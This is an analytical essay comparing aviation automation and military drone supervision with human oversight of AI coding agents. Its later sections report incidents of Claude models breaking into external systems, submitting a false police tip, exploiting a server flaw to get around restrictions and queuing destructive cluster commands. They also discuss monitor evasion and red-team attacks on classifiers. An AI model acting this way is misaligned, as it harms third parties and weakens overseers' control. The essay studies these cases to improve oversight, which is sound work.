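The Air Force ordered its first two designs into production in June 2026, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the Air Force expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. It is buying the software separately and plans to choose one main supplier from three competing companies by summer 2027. A common architecture lets it move software between the two types of aircraft, so a pilot who is used to a jet could later find it flown by another company's software.

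In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a prototype FQ-44A from the air. Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes how the pilot sent broad tactical instructions and the software worked out the maneuvers. Later that month, several Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) flew in formation and practiced tactics against distant air targets, using software from Shield AI. Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

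UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports that four of the jets have since flown to Florida for Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for either design. Boeing's MQ-28, a similar aircraft, had already flown with American and allied forces in the Pacific in June, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.

The Experimental Operations Unit is working out how to use these aircraft in combat. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes several days of flying at Creech Air Force Base, in which the unit operated the jets alongside crewed aircraft and outside the usual test program. The unit would be a good place for an ethnographer to start studying CCA, because its members are forming habits that later squadrons may inherit. Getting permission would probably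 be at least as hard as it was for Elish.

The Air Force has not made clear how many jets one pilot will manage. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that past proposals range from three to eight. On December 1, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that the Air Force could end up "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything.

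AI also flies some aircraft with a pilot still on board. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, reports that an AI agent (software that chooses how to carry out a task) has flown a modified F-16 whose pilot can take back control with a switch. The pilot has to supervise the agent while doing other work, and *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) treats dividing attention between the two as one of the main difficulties.

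### Machines that draw up battle plans

The Air Force has better numbers on AI that helps battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and plan responses to threats. In 2025 it tested such tools in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third trial, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on simulated problems, such as how to get a bomber to its target with enough fuel, escorts and electronic support.

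DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports initial results in which people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

The difference in speed is too large to dismiss. The difference in quality is less certain, because the figures came from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program, and compared the best machine with typical people. A fairer test would also compare the best machine with the best officers. The simulation couldn't fully model the weather, so people had to add events such as airfield closures by hand.

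The figures also don't measure how well an officer and a machine do together, which matters because the Air Force wants people to make the final decision. If 97 percent of the plans are sound, an officer will see about one bad plan in 33. People who produce a valid plan less than half the time may not be good at spotting it, although checking a plan is usually easier than writing one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and valued it as a starting point, which suggests that officers were editing the plans as well as approving them.

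*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in another 2025 trial, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to review them all. The systems therefore ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, so an officer who reads only the top few is relying on the ranking as much as on the plans.

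The 2026 trials have produced fewer public numbers. A two-week experiment called MASH combined tools from the earlier sprints. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions but gives no measurements. A later sprint put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew. According to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, researchers collected data on the operators' workload, but the article gives no figures.

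Speed may also help less than the trials suggest. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that Ohlund pointed out that Air Force battle managers have no authority to carry out space or cyber operations. A machine can take less than a minute to write a plan that combines an air strike with a cyberattack, but the battle manager would still have to wait for somebody else to approve the cyberattack.

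### Parents and dog handlers

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about trust, ethics and autonomous teammates that would fly beside them. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents of a machine that was still developing.

Like parents, they would feel responsible for what the machine did. If it behaved unethically at this early stage, they might not trust it any less, much as a parent doesn't give up on a small child who hits someone. Once they felt it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it for the same behavior. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, which they doubted they could do. They would also expect some sign that it was improving or planned to improve.

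The sample is small, and the pilots were mostly predicting their own reactions. A pilot who forgives a hypothetical machine might feel differently after a real one killed a civilian.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports an experiment in which people did a task with a simulated teammate that committed ethical violations and then apologized for them or denied them. In focus groups afterward, participants said they trusted the teammate less, although they might still trust it to do its job. Neither the apologies nor the denials restored trust. This fits with the pilots' requests for understanding and improvement, which an apology doesn't provide.

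The comparison with a child has another weakness, because a child grows up gradually and remains the same person. Shield AI expects the Air Force to be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. The update might fix a fault or introduce one, so a pilot who had judged the machine mature would have to judge it again. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) quotes Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, as saying that operators have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time". He recommends simulations and exercises, which seems sensible, but experience with one version of the software is only partial evidence of how the next will behave.

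In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has supervised CCA software in flight instead recalls changing "in a single keystroke" from a pilot into something like a dog handler. On its first live flight in a CCA, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed and stay inside an area on the map, which an ordinary autopilot could have done easily. The software made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot ordered a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of a collision.

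The pilot nevertheless argues that the Air Force should stop treating every surprise as a malfunction. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a person would follow the new boundary, but an agent might cut across the corner to cover more ground, which could be an improvement. The pilot wants a manual for supervising agents that rates tasks by how hard they are for the software, estimates the risk as a probability, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare.

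This is a good argument for writing the manual, but the wrong turn shows how hard the manual would be to use. The pilot had a pre-planned heading ready and an expert on call, and a fighter pilot in combat could not count on either. Test pilots trusted Auto-GCAS partly because they recognized its recovery maneuver from their training. Pilots will find it hardest to tell an agent's good idea from a fault when it does something they would not have thought of, which is also when the agent is most useful.

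### Four drones, one of them faulty

A pilot who supervises several CCAs has to judge the reliability of each one. In laboratory experiments, people who saw one automated aid make errors also came to trust the reliable aids beside it less. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. In combat, it could lead a pilot to stop trusting four drones when only one was faulty, and so lose the use of three good ones.

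Joseph Lyons, who had surveyed fighter pilots about Auto-GCAS, tested for this effect with Janine Mator and other colleagues in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 experienced fighter pilots, some retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, they watched four CCA for errors, reported odd behavior, and picked one to strike a ground target.

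Four of the scenarios included a drone that made errors. Each pilot judged 24 drones: four faulty ones, 12 sound ones in groups with a faulty one, and eight in groups with no fault. The pilots did not trust the sound drones significantly less when a faulty one was present. The researchers also gave some drones different names and supposed abilities to see whether this would help pilots tell them apart, but it made no clear difference. The faulty drones added to the pilots' mental workload.

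The pilots may have done better than the people in earlier experiments because they had years of practice at judging aircraft and wingmen. But the study included only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. Lyons called it a single study with a small sample and asked others to repeat it.

Pilots in the simulator were right to keep trusting the other drones, because the researchers had made those drones reliable. That trust may not be justified elsewhere. An error caused by one drone's damaged sensor reveals little about the rest, but if all four run the same software, an error by one is evidence about the others.

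Suppose a group of drones runs the same new software, and there is a 5 percent chance that this version is bad. A drone makes a serious error on 20 percent of missions if the version is bad and on 1 percent if it is good. Before the flight, the chance of a serious error from any one drone is about 2 percent. After one drone fails, the software is slightly more likely than not to be bad, and the chance of an error from each of the others rises to about 11 percent. Under these assumptions, some contagion is appropriate, meaning that a pilot should rely less on the other drones after seeing one fail. The Air Force's plan for one main software supplier makes shared faults more likely, so pilots will need to know whether a failure comes from a shared fault or one specific to that drone. A simulator study could test how pilots respond to each kind by giving some pilots drones with a common fault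 and others drones with separate ones.

### Two hundred hours in a light airplane

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in real flight instead of a simulator, using about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The aircraft was a two-seat light airplane in Canada that could fly with or without a person aboard. Its software could taxi, take off, cruise and land, and a safety pilot in the cockpit or on the ground could take over.

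Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from their own tests. They rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. Wang and colleagues call the second rating the trust threshold. The person takes over when the threshold exceeds their trust.

| Phase of flight | What the pilots and engineers reported |
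|---|---|
| Taxi | Low risk and a low threshold, but pilots sometimes took over because the software drove too gently |
| Takeoff | The threshold rose with speed, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch |
| Cruise | Trust slowly grew as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | The threshold rose fastest and reached its highest level |

The threshold is a useful addition to Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust. A pilot who switches off the software before landing may trust it as much as before but need more from it. The taxi result shows that pilots also take over when they are merely impatient. The engineers who saw the same slow taxiing thought the system was performing as it should.

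On some flights the team rocked the airplane back and forth to measure how it responded. The pilots would accept larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. A pilot moving the stick can anticipate the airplane's next movement in a way that a passenger can't. After takeoff, a sudden dip of the nose made the pilots distrust the software even when the dip was safe.

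The ratings are fairly weak evidence. Nobody recorded them during the flights, and the testers worked them out partly from when the pilot had disconnected the software, so the finding that pilots disconnect it when trust falls below the threshold is partly circular. The video of the pilots' hands is better evidence because it was made during the flights. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, the company that makes the software, and a slow, unarmed airplane is very different from a CCA. Still, this study comes closer than the others to observing people at work with an AI-flown aircraft, and it recorded details, such as the hovering hand, that a questionnaire would probably have missed.

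### Is the machine a teammate?

Air Force officials and many researchers call this "human-machine teaming". Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian officer at the third DASH trial, said that nobody could win the next war without "machine teammates". Wang and colleagues write that modern autopilots are no longer "dumb and dutiful" and increasingly act as partners.

The word does fit the way the F-22 pilot worked, because the pilot gave the uncrewed jet a job, as one would a wingman, rather than the heading and altitude one would give an autopilot. Thinking of the pilot and the jet as a team also leads designers to ask how the pilot will know what the jet is about to do, and how much it should report. Good human wingmen don't report everything they see, and Cropsey's worry about drowning in data is largely that the machines will report too much.

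Members of a team usually want the same thing, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. A human wingman, like the leader, wants to win and get home. An uncrewed jet has whatever objectives its developers and commanders gave it, and these may leave out something that any pilot would take for granted. The pilot might then overtrust the jet because it is called a teammate.

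A more serious objection is that a jet flown by AI can't be held accountable. A human wingman who fires on the wrong vehicle can be made to explain the decision, and can lose a career or go to prison. The study of 14 pilots describes a teammate that "cannot bear moral weight", and this would remain true however well the machine flew. Withdrawing trust from the jet after a mistake might make later missions safer, but it wouldn't hold anyone accountable for the mistake.

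Defenders can reply that a team member doesn't need to be fully accountable. A trainee belongs to a crew even though an instructor answers for much of what the trainee does. This is fair, and close to how the 14 pilots saw their own position. But instructors and parents strongly influence what their trainees and children learn, while a fighter pilot has very little influence over how a company trains its software. A pilot who still accepts a parent's responsibility for the software could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. The Air Force's software contracts may help a little, because a company gets its full license fee only if its product suits what operators need and say they want.

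The dog handler is a better comparison in this respect. Handlers and dogs cooperate, the dog often notices things the handler can't, and nobody expects to hold the dog responsible for a bite. But a handler trains with one dog for a long time, and nobody replaces it overnight with another that looks the same.

Whichever word the Air Force prefers, it will have to decide who is responsible for what. The test pilot expects that agents may one day control the aircraft from engine start to landing, except for choosing targets and using weapons. A person would then still be responsible for each shot, but it would be harder to decide who was responsible for a midair collision. Because people build their intentions and assumptions into every machine, as Mindell points out, others besides the supervising pilot could be questioned, such as the engineers who wrote the software and the officers who approved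 it. The test pilot wants the new manual to set out how far operators are responsible as conditions change, and warns that without it operators will have no reason to trust these aircraft or take responsibility for what the aircraft do.

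## What the findings imply for overseeing AI

The test pilot who supervised software in an uncrewed jet had years of flying experience and an expert on call. Most people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, have no comparable experience or expert help. They are still expected to provide human oversight, which means watching a system, correcting or stopping it, and answering for what it does. The fieldwork suggests some ways to design their job. Much of the evidence for testing these suggestions comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a coding agent called Claude Code. The company can see how millions of people's requests turn out, but it profits when customers let the agent do more.

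### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do and interpret its output correctly. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* says they must be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. An explanatory passage in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the system should help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

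These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act excludes military systems and leaves aircraft to aviation regulators.

Licensed pilots have struggled with nearly everything on this list. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied had passed their course but could not predict what the autoflight system would do in unusual situations. Awareness also doesn't help as much as the law seems to assume. Some pilots in the 1998 survey knew they should always check the mode display and still didn't. A company that warns its staff about automation bias may comply with the law without changing how they work.

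### What the overseer can see

A Boeing pilot could read the name of a mode without learning its targets or how the airplane would reach them. Someone supervising an AI agent can likewise read a list of commands, each of which looks harmless, without learning the agent's goal or how it will reach it. Designers should therefore show the goal, the limits the agent is working under and what it will do next, so that the overseer can compare them with the original request.

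Anthropic's data suggest that people do engage with this kind of information. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. A plan at least gives people something they can disagree with, but the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because most single actions are safe and people may reject a safe plan simply because they want something else.

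Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective at catching misbehavior than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A display could use the text to show any doubts it contains alongside the model's conclusions. Keeping the two together might have helped over Uruzgan, where doubt about a child's age was lost as people relayed the information. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. Overseers therefore also need to see what the agent has changed, such as which files it deleted and where it sent data.

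### When to interrupt

F-16 pilots ignored ground warnings that came too early, but accepted Auto-GCAS because it intervened only at almost the last moment. For an AI agent, the equivalent moment is just before an action that nobody can undo. Designers should save interruptions for those actions and let routine actions go ahead.

Claude Code originally did nearly the opposite, asking for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure the problem, the company later had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it.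 The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason than a developer to care about damage. That could explain why they caught so few dangerous commands overall, but not why they caught fewer as the session went on, since they had just as little at stake at the start. One would expect such a decline from the history of the F-16's warnings.

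People who use the agent for a long time change how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have had with Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they let every action go ahead without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which they interrupt the agent while it is working | 5% | About 9% |

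Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer actions one by one and step in more often while the agent is running. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent, which is roughly how an airline pilot supervises an autopilot.

This is plausible, but a less encouraging explanation would produce similar numbers. Someone who approves every step can say no when asked and seldom needs to interrupt, so interruptions would rise once the requests stopped, even if the user paid no more attention than before. People who dislike the tool also give up on it, so those with 750 sessions differ from beginners in more than practice. Like the Air Force's count of saves, a count of interruptions leaves out mistakes nobody caught. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another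 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent can also interrupt itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A coding agent that stops to ask a question can usually wait for the answer, whereas pilots have to respond immediately when an autopilot disconnects over the Atlantic. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

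By the same study's estimate, 0.8 percent of agents' actions through Anthropic's developer interface are irreversible. If a system required approval only for those, a person would get about one request for every 125 actions and might have the patience to read each one. But the estimate came from Claude, and deciding in advance which actions can't be undone is harder than measuring an aircraft's distance from a mountain.

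### Keeping overseers skilled

The Norwegian crews practiced flying by hand to keep the skill. An organization that uses AI could similarly have its overseers do some of the work themselves. It should also test them on failures they don't expect, since the crew of Air France 447 had practiced the loss of airspeed readings only in a scenario they knew in advance.

Researchers studying AI agents have learned more about how people supervise them than about whether people remain able to do so. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who directs an agent for half the working week probably writes less code by hand, but usage data can't show whether that person could still find a subtle fault in code. To learn that, researchers would have to test the same programmers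 without the agent, before they start using it and again a year or two later.

The reasons people give for interrupting agents suggest that technical skill matters, since a user can't supply missing technical context without knowing the subject. Many current users learned to program before agents existed. If the next generation learns mainly by supervising agents, it may have less to contribute. Companies could use the vendor's method as a drill, occasionally inserting a dangerous request that does nothing when approved, then showing employees what they missed. They would have to do this sparingly to keep the drill from becoming another nuisance.

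### How many independent checks

At Melbourne, the Emirates crew carefully compared two copies of the same wrong speeds. A second check is useful only if it relies on different information from the first, or at least tends to fail on different occasions. Designers should therefore ask where each checker gets its information before they add another.

The AI Act sets a minimum number of human checkers only for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks are sensible because they stop the second person from signing what the first one wrote. But if both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested name, they are in the same position as the analyst and the sensor operator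 who watch the same drone video. It would be better if one of them compared the faces without knowing the system's suggestion.

Anthropic's experiment with the testers shows how little a second check can add. The company ran the same dangerous commands past an automated check called auto mode, in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocks the risky ones. From the totals it published, one can work out how often the two checks agreed:

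| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. The testers and the classifier evidently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others.

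Using one AI model to check another raises the same concern, especially if both are versions of the same model. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of a model's work, for cases where Claude might have gotten onto the internet during security tests. The company found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered them only while preparing material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, so the outside check helped by making the company look again.

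### Time and power: the false police tip

Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to send the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing a person who matched the description. There was no witness, and according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page about the murder didn't describe a suspect.

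The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Anthropic reads the transcript as Claude producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. Officials didn't explain why the site had flagged it, so it is hard to know whether a more convincing tip would have gotten through.

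Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7, nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and nearly all of that delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

After Anthropic learned of the problem, it shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and later cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could change almost anything about its system, but no person or program had noticed the problem in time. A captain, by contrast, has the authority to refuse a flight but can't rewrite a confusing warning. An overseer needs both the information and the power to act on it. An overseer without that power could easily become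 what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Time for checking AI work is getting scarcer too. According to Inc. Russia's account of a letter that AISI's leaders sent the British prime minister in November 2026, the average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days' worth of AI work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. If checking the work took a sixth as long as doing it, checking would now fill nearly the whole day.

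These findings suggest that designers should limit how much work one person supervises, much as airlines limit how long pilots fly. The organization should also name someone who can suspend the system without first having to justify the lost output. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly says that oversight depends on the overseer having enough "AI literacy, training and authority". Of these, training is the easiest for a company to provide and authority the hardest, because overseers with authority will sometimes suspend the system and reduce output.

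### Three views of human oversight

Aviation gives some grounds for optimism about human oversight. Pilots misunderstood their autopilots for decades, yet airline flying became much safer while manufacturers improved displays, airlines changed their training and crews learned to check one another. People who think AI oversight can work the same way can point out that software is unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it, test it and compare it with the previous version. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff doubled their success rate on their hardest tasks with Claude Code, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models probably explain much of that. Still, it shows that people can intervene less often without getting worse work, and the company reasonably advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

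Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks human oversight mostly provides false comfort. Green surveyed 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and found evidence suggesting that people could not do the oversight required. The policies also gave governments an excuse to use faulty or controversial algorithms, since somebody was supposedly watching. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) excerpts an article in which Green and a co-author criticized officials and companies who look to human involvement for a "regulatory fix". A university news item, *Green* (Hindi, 2025), quotes Green as saying that overseers often work on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

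The testers who approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands clearly illustrate Green's first point. The Uber safety driver in Arizona illustrates the second, because having a person in the seat made the car look supervised. Green's survey covered government decisions about people, where an overseer may never learn whether a decision was right. A programmer usually finds out sooner. Green would still allow human checking, but would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopted it. A regulator could apply the same rule to an AI agent by requiring a test with planted errors.

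If people miss so much, machines may have to do most of the monitoring. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands in the experiment, and did equally well in long and short sessions. In one example from its own offices, Anthropic reports that Claude attempted to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units into which a computing cluster divides its work. Claude had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of GPUs, or AI chips, during training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 percent to 7 percent.

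Another reason to have machines do the checking is the amount of material. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, reviewing them by hand would have taken more than 75 years of full-time work. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warns in its letter that if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems.

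The case for letting machines approve routine commands is already convincing, even though Anthropic tested its own product. The case for using them beyond routine commands is weaker. Anthropic says that 10 percent of sessions at one customer include a blocked action, but it doesn't say how many of those actions were dangerous, and F-16 pilots would understand why that matters. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports that an AI monitor can falter when another model's written reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A classifier also checks only for problems its designers thought of, and the people who wrote Claude's instructions for the web-page task didn't think of forms.

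Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. This is similar to Auto-GCAS, which acts when there is no time to ask the pilot, except that Auto-GCAS then returns control to the pilot and the classifier doesn't return it to the model. People still have to decide what the classifier should block and what to do after it blocks something. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

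### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Airline pilots hold licenses, train for each type of airplane and take regular simulator tests. Even with this training, the A320 pilots Barbara Holder and Hutchins studied still had not fully grasped managed descent after 18 months. Supervising a coding agent requires only a subscription, and many users are new to it. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so at least half of its users then had less than about two months' experience with it.

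The A320 also stayed much the same for those 18 months. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and offering Opus 5 by August, and it changes the software around the models continually. What an overseer has learned about an agent's weaknesses may be out of date before the overseer knows them well. Regulators certify an autopilot before an airline can use it and review significant changes, but AI agents have no equivalent. Learning a system through long experience is therefore the hardest part of aviation's advice to apply, and regular testing of overseers with the current version would have to partly replace the experience that pilots rely on.

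The Reaper crews are a better comparison than the airline pilots for people overseeing AI agents, because an agent produces mostly text and the crews also work from screens and chat messages. Airline pilots get physical signs of what the plane is doing, such as the push of the engines or the sound of the old trim wheel.

Aviation has public accident reports and NASA's collection of near-miss reports, whereas AI companies mostly investigate themselves. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic voluntarily reported the police tip and other incidents, but withheld the names of most affected organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The White House has since required AI companies to notify it of security incidents and correct them, according to an Axios report cited by Khaleej Times. These notifications could start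 a shared record if other companies and the people who supervise their agents can learn from them.

A mistake by one airplane's autopilot affects that airplane, but a company may run the same AI model in a very large number of conversations at once. A fault that appears once in a million transcripts would appear about 480 times in the 481 million that Anthropic searched. Each overseer might see it once or never, and might dismiss it as a fluke. Someone has to collect the reports and notice that they describe the same fault, which is more the company's job than any individual user's.

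An autopilot also doesn't look for a way around its limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic classed most of the behavior it disclosed as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model got an error from a university's online analysis tool, then found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Like a pilot, an overseer of AI agents needs to know what the system will do within its rules, but the overseer also has to consider which rules the agent might get around. Cockpit fieldwork has little to offer on that second question.

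Pilots can usually tell whether the airplane is where it should be, even if they don't know why, but an overseer who lacks the expertise to do an AI agent's work may be unable to judge it at all. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort, so programmers' habits may not spread to those fields. In such cases, a second opinion from somebody who has not seen the agent's answer may be the only real check, and it takes nearly as much effort as doing the work without the agent.

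Some of the differences make AI easier to oversee. An overseer can stop most AI agents and take an hour to think, provided the agent isn't halfway through something dangerous to leave unfinished, whereas nobody can pause an airliner in flight while the crew works out what went wrong. Researchers can also run the same model through the same situation as often as they like, while the Munich researchers had nine crews and 18 flights. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded.
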